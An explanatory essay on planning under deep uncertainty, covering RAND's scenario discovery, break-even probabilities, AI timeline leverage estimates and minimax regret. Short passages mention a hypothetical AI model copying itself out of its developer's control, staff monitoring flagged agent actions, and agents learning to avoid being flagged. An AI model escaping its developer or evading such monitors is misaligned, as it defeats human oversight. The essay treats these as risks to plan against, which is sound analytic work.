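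*Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty* (Lempert 2008) describes how RAND built the simulation. The researchers took climate projections from 21 global models, giving more weight to models that reproduced the past climate well and agreed with the others. For 2000 to 2030, the likely range was from a 19% decrease to an 8% increase in winter precipitation, and from almost no summer warming to about 2°C. The researchers then rearranged local weather records to produce hundreds of realistic sequences that followed these trends.

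They first tried four conventional scenarios, combining two factors that seemed important, the climate and whether the agency met its own targets for recycling and groundwater. In the wetter climate, the agency had no shortages even if it missed its targets. In the hotter, drier climate, it had shortages in 19% of years if it met its targets and 42% if it missed them. The natural conclusion was that the agency should concentrate on meeting its targets.

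The researchers then ran the plan through 200 futures that varied in six ways. The agency decided that the plan failed if its total cost, including the cost of any shortages, was at least 20% higher than in the best-estimate case, which put the limit at $3.75 billion. The plan failed in 120 of the 200 runs. Lempert and colleagues report that high costs arose from three conditions in combination:

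- precipitation fell by 10% or more;
- the share of rainwater that seeped down into the region's aquifers fell by 3% or more;
- climate change reduced imported supplies more than the agency expected.

One of the three factors was seepage into the aquifers, which the conventional scenarios had not included. Missing the recycling and groundwater targets was not among the three, although the conventional scenarios had made it look decisive. In this way, a computer search can add to expert judgment about which factors matter.

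Lempert and colleagues say that if the three conditions do not all occur, the plan "should fare reasonably well". But according to Lempert's 2008 presentation, the three factors explain only 70% of the high-cost cases. If that figure is the coverage of the box, about 36 of the 120 failures happened outside it, so the agency could still overspend even if the three conditions did not all occur.

RAND compared nine strategies over the same 200 futures. The simplest change was to keep the 2005 plan but check it every five years, and take further action if supplies had fallen too far behind demand. This alone reduced failures from 120 to about 30. The agency chose to do this and also to expand recycling and the storage of surplus water for dry years, which cut failures to 25.

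The last improvement looks small, and the counts can't show whether it was worth making, because that depends on what the extra work cost and how likely the three conditions were. The planners would have needed a break-even probability, above which hedging against the dry future is a better use of money than the alternatives. Lempert and colleagues' summary doesn't provide one. It ranks the strategies by how hard they would be to carry out, because RAND had no better cost data. The study showed the agency clearly where its plan was weak, but left managers to judge how much to spend on addressing the weakness.

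RAND also surveyed the managers, local politicians and residents who attended its workshops. They rated scenario discovery as more useful for planning than conventional scenarios, but strongly disagreed that it was easy to explain to decision-makers. After the final workshop, 35% said the consequences of bad climate change now seemed more serious, and 40% thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely than they had before. The climate projections may have given some of them good reason to change their views. But a search for failures is not designed to show how likely they are, and people who spend a day looking at failures may come to expect them.

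In *Scenarios Emergent!*, Lempert describes an experiment with a similar result. People managed a simulated fishery using a computer tool that presented the future either as scenarios or as forecasts. Those who saw scenarios paid more attention to the worse cases and chose robust strategies more often. RDM's supporters hope for this effect, but it would be a drawback if the worse cases were too unlikely to deserve the attention.

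Other water agencies have adopted the method. The region's main water importer has tested its long-term plans in roughly this way since 2010. It later paid for a full RDM analysis of its 2015 plan, according to RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*.

### Hidden probabilities

When a plan fails in 120 of 200 runs, RDM's users don't claim that it has a 60% chance of failure, because they adopted the method to avoid having to agree on probabilities. Critics reply that the choice of which futures to simulate still implies probabilities.

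Under deep uncertainty, as Arzamasov notes, analysts usually pick a range for each input and sample it uniformly, so that every value in the range is equally common and no value outside it appears. The choice of range affects how many runs fail, even when the plan and the climate stay the same, though analysts may regard this convention as neutral. Suppose they sampled winter precipitation evenly over the range from the climate models, from a 19% decrease to an 8% increase. A decrease of 10% or more would then occur in a third of the runs. It would occur in 22% of them if the range stopped at a 15% decrease, and in 45% if it extended to a 25% decrease.

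The mix of runs affects some results more than others. The rainfall level at which the simulated plan starts to fail depends on the model, not on how often the analysts sample dry years, as long as they run enough cases near that level. Coverage and density do change with the mix, and so does any ranking of plans by how often they fail. If one plan is weak in droughts and another is weak when demand grows quickly, including more droughts will make the first plan look worse.

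The results also depend on how failure is defined. In the water study, a future in which the plan cost $3.8 billion counted as a failure, and so did one of Lempert's examples, a hot, dry future in which it cost $5.3 billion. A different cost limit would have changed the number of failures and possibly the box. Counting failures also treats them all as equally bad.

Planners can also use a computer to design plans. They commonly design them for a single reference future and then check how they perform in others. Eker and Kwakkel cite an earlier study by Watson and Kasprzyk, who found that a plan's performance depended on the scenario for which the computer had designed it. Watson and Kasprzyk had chosen their scenarios from the conditions that made a plan fail. Eker and Kwakkel object that this ignores milder futures, that picking a few scenarios from the many that cause failure is fairly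 arbitrary, and that one plan's weaknesses may be irrelevant to another.

Their own procedure keeps only futures that turn out badly on every measure, then picks the few that differ most from one another. They tried it on a standard test problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year. It produced more robust plans and a wider choice of compromises than designing for the reference future alone. The experiment shows that the futures analysts choose at the start can affect which plans they consider. But the lake is imaginary, and the experiment doesn't show how much a wider or narrower range would have changed the results of a real study.

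RDM's defenders answer that probabilities belong at the end of the analysis, where people can see them and disagree about them. Their best example is terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and Congress passed a law that promised to compensate them for very large losses if they resumed. When the law came up for renewal in 2007, nobody could say reliably whether it would save taxpayers money. RAND ran a model through thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain factors and found that the two that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the amount Congress would pay uninsured owners.

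RAND drew a map with one factor on each axis and shaded the area in which the law saved taxpayers money. Readers could find the point that matched their own beliefs and see whether the law saved money there. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the law would cost taxpayers money because they assumed that Congress would pay uninsured owners nothing after a large attack. The map showed that the law saved money at almost any other level of compensation. The disagreement therefore depended on a guess about how Congress would act, which its members were well placed to judge.

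Lempert's second example is the Colorado River, where the US Bureau of Reclamation ran its models through more than 24,000 futures. A later study used the results to work out how probable the most demanding scenarios would have to be to justify going beyond current management. The people involved could then argue about whether the true probability was above or below that threshold, which is easier than agreeing on an exact number.

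This is a good reply when the main result is a map, because the boundary on the map doesn't depend on how often the analysts sampled each side of it. It's less convincing about the earlier stages. RAND's analysts found the two important factors by varying all 17, and a factor they had varied only slightly would have looked unimportant however much it mattered. The reply also doesn't help when the main result is a count, as it was in the water study. Analysts can partly address the problem by repeating the search with wider ranges and a different definition of failure, and reporting which conclusions change.

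### Applying the method to AI

Most scenario work on AI still relies on people's judgment. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that neither AI experts nor forecasting methods predict AI reliably, and recommends also testing strategies against several scenarios. RAND has run exercises in which participants respond to an imagined crisis over artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Such exercises can reveal how officials might behave, but each covers only one or a few futures.

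*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the most direct argument for using RDM. The leading AI companies publish policies that say which dangerous capabilities would make them add safeguards or delay a release. Mengesha thinks these policies are reasonably good at controlling one company's decisions but give little guidance on what companies and governments should do together if prevention fails. In one of the paper's examples, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself further, and existing policies don't say who should respond or how.

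Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel with rotating members. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan for every relevant scenario, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two organisations each expecting the other to shut down a server. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to government contracts or computing power. Some might also have to post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

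The registry would make it easier to find failures of coordination, which no organisation can see by looking only at its own plan. But it would lack RDM's systematic search, because the panel would pick the scenarios by judgment. RAND developed scenario discovery partly because such choices can look arbitrary or biased. The water study's conventional scenarios, for example, left out the seepage problem. Mengesha accepts that the library could be too narrow or too broad, that interested parties might influence it, and that organisations could file impressive plans they had no ability to carry out. Regular drills would help with the last problem.

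Mengesha runs no simulation, and the paper's example of governments already using this kind of analysis concerns British support for nuclear power. RAND's own recent review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), suggests that exploratory modelling "could supplement" the methods AI forecasters use now, which implies that few have tried it. (Language models drafted most of the review under the researchers' direction, and the researchers checked it.) Sarma and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, serious and difficult, particularly those nobody has prepared for. They recommend investments that should be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and better ways of testing AI systems. They argue for these investments but don't test them as an RDM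 study would, by running them through many futures and counting those in which they fell short.

The main obstacle is the lack of a suitable model. Sarma and colleagues find no validated model of how advances in AI capabilities change society. The best-known forecasting models estimate when AI will reach a given level, and small changes in some of their assumptions can shift the estimate by decades. As of early 2026, nobody had systematically replicated the two most influential ones or tried to break them.

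An RDM analysis could handle uncertain numbers, because it is designed to vary them. The structure of the model is a harder problem. The water model could rely on physical facts, such as that an agency cannot deliver water it doesn't have, but there is no equally secure account of how an AI system might develop harmful aims, escape detection and cause damage. A search can only find failures the model can produce, so thousands of runs will not reveal a way of failing that the modellers left out.

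A usable model would also have to include the plan. Models that forecast when AGI will arrive don't contain a company's monitoring system or a government's power to halt training, so they can't show whether either would help. The modellers would need to represent such measures, agree on what counts as failure, and make the model fast enough to run thousands of times.

Much of the improvement in the water study came from checking the plan every five years and correcting it. But Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI advances quickly, even annual assessments will be too slow, and many of the preparations they recommend might not be ready in time. They also point out that AI systems have already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable without causing any dramatic change in policy. A simulation of an adaptive AI plan should therefore include delays between a warning and the response,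 and some futures in which nobody responds, because leaving these out would make waiting look safer than it is.

Narrower questions may be easier to simulate. Suppose a company uses software to flag suspicious actions by its AI agents, and its staff can check 2,500 flagged actions a day. If the agents take a million harmless actions a day and the software wrongly flags 0.1% of them, the staff receive 1,000 false alarms. If either the number of actions or the rate of false alarms doubles, they receive 2,000 and can still cope. If both double, they receive 4,000 and fall behind. Anyone can work this out by hand with two factors, but with a dozen, including staff absences, the time each check takes and how often real sabotage occurs, a computer search could find combinations that the company had missed. The search would not reveal that an agent had learned to avoid being flagged unless the modellers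 had included that possibility.

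## Weighing scenarios by how much extra work would change

If planners can fund only one project, then by expected-value reasoning they should pick the one that lowers the total chance of failure most. In the invented example with scenarios A, B and C, scenario A has a probability of 70%, and the project for it lowers the chance of failure in that scenario by one percentage point, so its marginal value is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007. The project for B lowers the chance of failure in its scenario by five points, for a value of 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. The project for C lowers it by 20 points, for a value of 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.010. The planners should fund the project for B because it has the highest marginal value.

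If B's project lowered the chance of failure only from 20% to 18%, it would be worth 0.005, less than either of the others. The money should then go to C, even though B is the largest source of expected loss.

B's lead over C is narrow. The project for C is worth 0.20 times the probability of C, so it is worth more than B's project once that probability passes a break-even point of 0.0125 / 0.20 = 6.25%, provided the extra probability comes from A. Planners can calculate the break-even probability for any scenario by dividing the value of the best alternative project by the reduction in failure they would get if the scenario occurred. If a failure in C did ten times as much damage as one in B, C's break-even probability would fall to 0.625%.

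As in the Colorado River study, people who disagree about a probability may still agree on which side of the threshold it falls. A committee member who puts C at 8% and one who puts it at 20% can both vote for its project, but members who put it at 1% and 20% still have to resolve their disagreement. But the threshold is only as reliable as the estimated gain. If C's project would lower the chance of failure by 10 points rather than 20, C would need a probability above 12.5%.

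### The logistic argument

Planners seldom know how much a project would achieve. One shortcut is to infer it from how well the plan already does in each scenario. The shortcut assumes that the chance of success, s, follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic function:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(d − w))

Here w is the amount of work done and d is the difficulty of the problem, in the same units. When they are equal, the chance of success is 50%. Rearranging the formula gives the odds of success, s / (1 − s) = e^(w − d), so each extra unit of work multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, whatever the starting odds.

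The effect of extra work on the chance of success depends on the starting chance. The slope of the curve is s(1 − s), where s is the chance of success, so it is 0.25 when s is 50% but 0.0099 when s is 1% or 99%. A tenth of a unit of work therefore raises a 50% chance to about 52.5%, a 99% chance to about 99.1%, and a 1% chance to about 1.1%.

To compare scenarios, planners multiply the slope by each scenario's probability. If a scenario has a probability of 90% and the plan has a 99% chance of success in it, extra work there is worth 0.90 × 0.0099 = 0.0089 per unit. If another scenario has a probability of only 5% but the plan has a 50% chance of success in it, extra work there is worth 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 per unit. The second scenario is the better target even though the first is 18 times as likely. But if the plan had only a 1% chance of success in the second scenario, work on it would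 be worth just 0.0005 per unit. This is an argument for working on scenarios in which the plan is moderately vulnerable rather than those in which it is nearly hopeless.

Shlegeris uses this argument in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* to explain why some AI safety researchers concentrate on scenarios worse than they expect. He says many prominent researchers put the chance of catastrophe well below 50%. In the futures they expect, safety work will probably succeed anyway, so their own work matters more in surprisingly bad futures. He adds that people who put the chance above 50% should instead aim at futures better than they expect.

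An imaginary optimist gives an 85% probability to an easy future with a 2% chance of failure, and 15% to a hard one with a 50% chance of failure. An imaginary pessimist gives 85% to a future with a 98% chance of failure, and 15% to one with a 50% chance. Their overall estimates of failure are about 9% and 91%. For both, a unit of work is worth 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0375 if it is aimed at the future with a 50% chance of failure, and 0.85 × 0.02 × 0.98 ≈ 0.0167 if it is aimed at the future they expect. Both should therefore prepare for the less likely future, which is worse than the optimist expects and better than the pessimist expects.

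Shlegeris credits the point about pessimists to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who made it in MIRI's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In the dialogue, Amber has invested in a company building drones to trade goods in countries with poor markets. Its boss, Mr. Topaz, sees no need to worry much about security. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him, because even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be valuable.

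Coral replies that effort doesn't add percentage points in this way. Good advice might make Topaz five times as likely to succeed, but this would only change the odds against him from 1,000,000:1 to 200,000:1, and his chance would still round to 0.0%. Coral would find it worth looking for improvements to a project that started with a 15% chance. Multiplying that project's odds by five would raise its chance to about 47%, a gain in probability roughly 80,000 times as large as Topaz's.

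### Peak and trough defence

Shlegeris says that people who work on global catastrophic biological risks often reason like this too. His example is Andrew Snyder-Beattie's *peak defense vs trough defense in biosecurity*. Peak defence is the strongest protection anyone has, and trough defence is the protection of the people who have least. Snyder-Beattie's hypothesis is that if a pandemic ever caused an existential catastrophe, one from which humanity could not recover, it would be because people entirely lacked some capability, rather than because they had not spread it widely enough. A planner who cares most about human survival might therefore try to ensure that someone can develop a vaccine at all, rather than work on faster approval or wider distribution.

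A partial defence may already put humanity near the top of the logistic curve, where survival is very likely. A vaccine that reached only a tenth of the world's population could protect about 800 million people. Protecting more people could save billions of lives but would add little to humanity's chance of surviving. The choice between peak and trough defence therefore depends on what the planner counts as failure. A health ministry that counts deaths has good reason to prefer wider distribution.

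Readers of Snyder-Beattie's post raised practical difficulties. One pointed out that a vaccine or drug must also be usable in the disaster it is meant for, when supply chains may have broken down and medical staff may be scarce. Another thought the worst case would require only two defences, a worldwide system for spotting new pathogens and good respirators, which have existed for decades. The hard part would be persuading governments and individuals to stock respirators and practise using them. If that reader is right, the worst case could come from poor distribution after all.

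Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity programme at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has since argued for protecting whole populations. In an interview with Rob Wiblin published by 80,000 Hours, he said governments should stockpile enough protective equipment for everyone. If the price fell to $10 and each item lasted 20 years, this would cost 50 cents per person per year. He put the cost for the United States at 1% of the $10 billion a year it spends on missile defence, though for about 340 million people it would be closer to 2%. He also said that some defences could be surprisingly affordable and would at least buy time for more expensive ones. When a defence costs so little and also works in the worst case, planners have less need to choose between the peak and the trough.

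### When advanced AI will arrive

AI safety planners face a similar choice over timelines, or forecasts of how soon advanced AI will arrive. If it arrives within a year or two, they must rely on the people and methods they already have. If it takes a decade, they can train new researchers, build organisations, and support junior politicians who may later hold senior office.

Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) compares three scenarios, in which AI systems fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates the "leverage" of work in each scenario, meaning the work's expected impact if that scenario occurs, regardless of how likely the scenario is. For work to prevent AI systems from taking over, leverage is the reduction in the risk of takeover multiplied by the value of a future without one. Planners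 can easily overlook the value of that future. For instance, preventing a takeover achieves less if a small group of people then seizes power or a war destroys much of civilisation.

The note's two authors separately estimated the chance that a future without AI takeover would be close to the best possible. They broke this chance into four probabilities, each conditional on everything in the rows above it having gone well.

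| Condition | First author, 2027 | First author, 2035 | Second author, 2027 | Second author, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 16.0% | 19.5% |
| They reflect well and can bargain with people who hold other values | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
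| All four | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

The first author's 2027 estimate is almost five times the second's, but only the ratio between scenarios affects the choice. For the first author, the future is worth 29% more if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, and for the second it is worth 54% more. Forethought summarises this as 30–50%. Both also rate 2035 above 2045, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then. (The first author's figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 that Forethought reports, which reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.)

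A planner who aims to prevent takeover therefore has more leverage in the 2027 scenario only if the work would reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more there. Forethought thinks this is plausible for experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once, because people with the right skills will be scarce if AI arrives soon. But it recommends that funders focus on scenarios closer to 2035, because new projects take time to set up and it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively before 2027. Later, funders might also be able to hire large numbers of AI workers to do safety research.

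Forethought tentatively favours the 2045 scenario for work that would improve a future without takeover, such as preventing coups. It expects takeover to be less likely if AI arrives later, so the improvements would be more likely to matter.

Adding probabilities to these estimates gives a break-even probability for each kind of planner. Suppose that only the 2027 and 2035 scenarios are possible, and that a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover twice as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one. If the future is worth v times as much in the 2035 scenario, the researcher should prepare for the 2027 scenario if its probability exceeds v / (v + 2), which is 39% if v is 1.3 and 43% if v is 1.5. For a funder who could reduce the risk only half as much in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 one, the threshold is v / (v + 0.5), or 72–75% for the same values of v. The researcher and the funder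 could therefore be right to prepare for different scenarios even if they agree on every forecast.

### The argument from neglect

Many people in AI safety think short timelines deserve extra attention because they are neglected. If advanced AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on making it safe and governments will have had little time to respond, so each person's contribution should matter more. If the benefit of safety research grows with the logarithm of total effort, one more researcher adds ten times as much to a field of 500 people as to a field of 5,000.

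Neglect can raise or lower the value of extra work, depending on where the scenario is on the logistic curve. If neglect lowers the chance of success from 90% to 70%, the slope rises from 0.09 to 0.21, so extra work becomes more valuable. But if it lowers the chance from 10% to 2%, the slope falls from 0.09 to about 0.02. Someone who argues for working on a scenario because it is neglected also needs to show that the problem can still be solved in the time left.

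A version of this argument based on timing doesn't depend on the curve. People who prepare for AI arriving in 2027 can still turn to the later scenario if it is late, but those who start with 2035 will have missed their chance if it is early. This favours doing the urgent work first where the later work can wait, but Forethought objects that some of it can't. Money, researchers and knowledge can all grow over time, and Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which includes many people worried about AI, at 10–25% a year. At those rates, the community would be two to six times as large after eight years. Recruiting students or building a safety field in China also takes years to produce results, so starting in 2028 may be too late.

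### How new forecasts change the choice

Forecasts of AI progress can change faster than most organisations can change their plans. In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI system good enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that they were somewhat more confident in them.

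Less than three months later, they made a much larger change. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of so large an effect by November had been less than 4%. Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the others, had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive before 2029. Now they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

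AI that can replace the best human researchers is close to what Forethought means by fully automated research and development, so the new forecast is directly relevant to the probability of the 2027 scenario. If a planner responded by raising that probability from 30% to 60%, the researcher in the example should switch to the 2027 scenario, because 60% is above the threshold of 39–43%. The funder should still prepare for 2035.

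Leverage estimates also change as time passes. Almost two years remained until the end of 2027 when Forethought published its note, but fewer than 14 months remained by the November update. A project that needs 18 months to produce results would have helped in the 2027 scenario if it had begun in January 2026, but not if it began in November. Planners who now think an early scenario such as 2027 is more likely should also check how much they can still do about it, because for some of them the value of working on it will have fallen.

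### Weaknesses in the estimates

The logistic curve is an assumption, and other curves give different answers. In the A, B, C example, the projects for B and C each cut failures by a quarter, from 20% to 15% in B and from 80% to 60% in C. Work might have this effect when failures have several separate causes, since fixing the cause of a quarter of the failures removes that quarter however vulnerable the plan is. If all work were like this, the largest gains would come in the scenarios where the plan was most vulnerable, including those that look almost hopeless.

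On the logistic curve, C's project would achieve much less. B's project raises the chance of success from 80% to 85%, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. Multiplying the odds in C by the same amount would raise the chance of success from 20% to only about 26%. C's break-even probability would then be about 20% instead of 6.25%. MIRI gives no data for the logistic curve, and Coral says only that success "often" follows one. Some problems follow neither curve. For example, a safeguard with a dozen essential parts may do nothing until engineers finish the last one.

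Planners can also misuse the curve by applying it to their overall chance of success instead of to each scenario. At an overall chance of 50%, the curve values extra work at 0.25 per unit, the highest possible value. But the 50% could be an average of two equally likely futures, one with a 99% chance of success and the other with a 1% chance. Extra work would then be worth only 0.0099 per unit in each future, and therefore overall. Even a single scenario may combine easier and harder cases that planners should consider separately.

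Estimates of gains are often little more than guesses. Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 in Forethought's table comes from the rows on values and reflection. If each author had given 2027 the same figures as 2035 in those rows, 2035's advantage would shrink from 29% to about 4% for the first author and from 54% to about 6% for the second. The first author calls the figures in both rows "illegible guesses", and the second felt especially unsure about reflection. Forethought acknowledges that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 ahead. The main lesson it draws is that planners should consider the value of the future they are trying to save. That lesson is more reliable than the figures, but it doesn't tell a funder which scenario to choose.

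The basic formula also assumes that the work doesn't affect which scenario occurs. Lifland and colleagues responded to their forecast by calling for AI companies to pause or slow down, which would make an early arrival less likely rather than prepare for it. The value of such work is the probability it moves multiplied by the difference in the chance of failure between the two scenarios. In the A, B, C example, moving one percentage point of probability from C to A is worth 0.01 × (0.80 − 0.02) = 0.0078, more than the whole project for A. Moving 1.6 points would match the project for B. Planners who only compare ways to cope with each scenario will miss work that changes how likely the scenarios are.

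### Planning inside convenient assumptions

The advice that pessimists should aim at better-than-expected futures is easy to abuse. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Amber suggests assuming that everything Coral has said is false, because she can't see how to win if it is true. Coral replies that someone might do this once in a lifetime, for a single unlikely assumption, and that doing it more often is "sheer madness". Each assumption makes the imagined future less likely, and people who add one whenever they meet a difficulty soon end up planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. If three independent assumptions each have a 30% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is less than 3%.

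A pessimist can guard against this by keeping the probability in the calculation. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 95% chance that the future is nearly hopeless, with a 1% chance of success, and a 5% chance that it is more hopeful, with a 50% chance of success. Work on the hopeful future is worth 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 per unit, and work on the nearly hopeless one is worth 0.95 × 0.0099 = 0.0094, so the planner can reasonably choose the hopeful one. But if that work would help only under a further assumption that has a 30% chance of being true, its value falls to 0.0038, and work on the nearly hopeless future becomes the better choice.

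*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky's pessimism about AI, recommends thinking like a losing card player who knows that most of the ways the game could go end in defeat, but keeps looking for "outs", the few that could still lead to a win. The essay concedes that this attitude might encourage people to plan around "comfortable improbabilities", which it advises against. Estimating how likely each assumption is to be true is harder than counting the cards left in a deck, and the people who most need a hopeful scenario to be true may not be the best judges of its probability.

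## Minimax regret and other rules for unreliable probabilities

To work out a project's marginal value, planners need a probability for the scenario it addresses. When they have no probability they trust, they can turn to rules that do without one. The statistician Abraham Wald studied a rule for people who don't know the probabilities or doubt that any exist. It picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and economists now usually call it maximin. If V(i, j) is the result of option i in scenario j, maximin picks the option i with the largest value of

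min over j of V(i, j)

In 1951 another statistician, Leonard Savage, called this rule "ultrapessimistic". He preferred to judge an option by its regret, the gap in a given scenario between what the option achieves and what the best available option would have achieved. Minimax regret picks the option i with the smallest value of

max over j of [max over k of V(k, j) − V(i, j)]

where k runs over all the available options. Savage found the word "regret" too emotional and wrote "loss" instead, but the name stuck. The economist Charles Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, warns that people sometimes confuse the two rules. They agree only in special cases, mainly when the best achievable result is the same in every scenario.

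Both rules fund the project for C in the example with scenarios A, B and C.

| Project funded | Failure in A | Failure in B | Failure in C | Worst chance of failure | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 20% | 80% | 80% | 0.20 |
| B | 2% | 15% | 80% | 80% | 0.20 |
| C | 2% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 0.05 |

If scenario C occurs, planners who funded A's or B's project miss a 20-point improvement. Planners who fund C's project miss at most the five points they could have gained in scenario B. Expected loss still favours B's project because C has a probability of only 5%, which neither rule takes into account.

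### When the worst scenario is nearly hopeless

Suppose instead that C's project would lower the chance of failure only from 80% to 79%. Maximin still selects it, because 79% is a slightly better worst case than 80%. The largest regrets are 0.05 for funding A, 0.01 for B and 0.05 for C, so minimax regret now selects B. The plan is as vulnerable in C as before, but a scenario causes regret only if some available option would have improved the outcome there. Minimax regret therefore favors work on weaknesses that planners can fix. Some AI developers similarly choose training situations by regret, because an agent learns little from a task that no agent could complete.

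Each project in the example helps in only one scenario, so planners using minimax regret fund the project with the largest gain in its own scenario. This is the marginal-value calculation without the probabilities. It gives the same answer as treating the three scenarios as equally likely, which is awkward for planners who adopted the rule to avoid guessing probabilities. The two methods can give different answers when a scenario is subdivided. If planners split B into ten versions, all improved equally by B's project, and gave the resulting 12 scenarios equal probability, they would fund B. Under minimax regret they would still fund C, because the extra versions of B do not raise any project's largest regret.

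Planners who can divide their money between projects may achieve a smaller maximum regret than those who must fund only one. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, considers a planner who has two treatments for a population of similar people and doesn't know which is better. To minimise the largest regret, the planner gives each treatment to some of them, which avoids the gross error of giving everybody the worse one. If each project's benefit in the original example is proportional to the money it receives, giving C 80% of the money and B 20% leaves a regret of 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 in scenario C and 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04 in scenario B, compared with a maximum regret of 0.05 from funding C alone. Under maximin all the money would go to C, and under expected loss it would all go to B. Such a split would not work for a safeguard that does nothing until engineers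 finish it.

### Ignoring the evidence

Savage objected to maximin mainly because it can make evidence worthless. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), he imagines someone who suspects that a ladder is defective. Replacing it has a payoff of −1. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10, for an injury, if it isn't. Maximin recommends replacing the ladder, because the worst result is then −1 rather than −10.

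Suppose the owner also has a free test that misses 5% of defective ladders and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. If the owner relies on the test and the ladder is defective, the average result is 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−10) = −1.45. This is worse than −1, so maximin still recommends throwing the ladder away, even after it passes. The same is true for any test that could miss a defect. Without a test, minimax regret also recommends throwing the ladder away, since the largest regret is 2 for throwing it away and 9 for using it. But relying on the test has a largest regret of only 0.05 × 9 = 0.45, so minimax regret recommends relying on the test.

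The problem extends beyond ladders. In *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023) prove that a maximin planner can ignore all the data in a large class of policy choices where even unlimited data would leave some uncertainty. Minimax regret has a different defect in this class, because when the data leave enough uncertainty, infinitely many ways of using them are equally good under the rule, and all of them sometimes choose the policy at random.

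*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo and A Proposed Policy* gives a simpler policy example.

In this 2024 paper, a planner knows how well off people are under the present policy but knows only how many of them would prefer a proposed one. A planner who uses maximin always keeps the present policy, however many people prefer the new one, because the new one might turn out worse. If welfare runs from 0 to 1 and now averages 0.4, a planner who uses minimax regret adopts the new policy when more than 40% of people prefer it, since those people might gain a great deal. Similarly, if an AI developer followed maximin strictly, no test would change the decision unless it could rule out the worst scenario altogether.

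### An option nobody picks

Minimax regret has its own well-known weakness. Adding an option can change the choice even if nobody picks the new option. Suppose two safety programmes, X and Y, have the following payoffs in two scenarios, with higher numbers better.

| Option | Payoff in scenario 1 | Payoff in scenario 2 | Largest regret without Z | Largest regret with Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
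| Y | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 0 | 9 | – | 8 |

With only X and Y available, minimax regret picks X. Adding Z raises the best achievable payoff in scenario 2 from 5 to 9, which raises X's regret there to 7. The rule then picks Y, even though the payoffs of X and Y haven't changed.

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. He thought an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the others. Savage compared the behaviour to telling a butcher that, since he has geese, you will take a duck instead of a chicken. The game theorist Ken Binmore went further at a 2009 conference and called the problem "Death to minimax regret", according to *Credible Planning under Uncertainty*, a chapter by Manski.

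Savage replied that nobody had claimed the rule finds the best option. He regarded it as a rule of thumb for people whose probabilities are too vague to determine which option is best. He also thought the behaviour looked less strange in a group. A banquet committee about to order chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck.

Manski objects that Chernoff gave no argument beyond intuition and never showed that the changed choice does harm. When minimax regret picks a single option, no other option is at least as good in every scenario and better in some. Manski also thinks the rule suits public policy, because a policy with a small largest regret is close to the best available whichever scenario occurs. The economist Amartya Sen argued similarly in 1993 that a rule can't be judged by its consistency across menus of options without considering the context.

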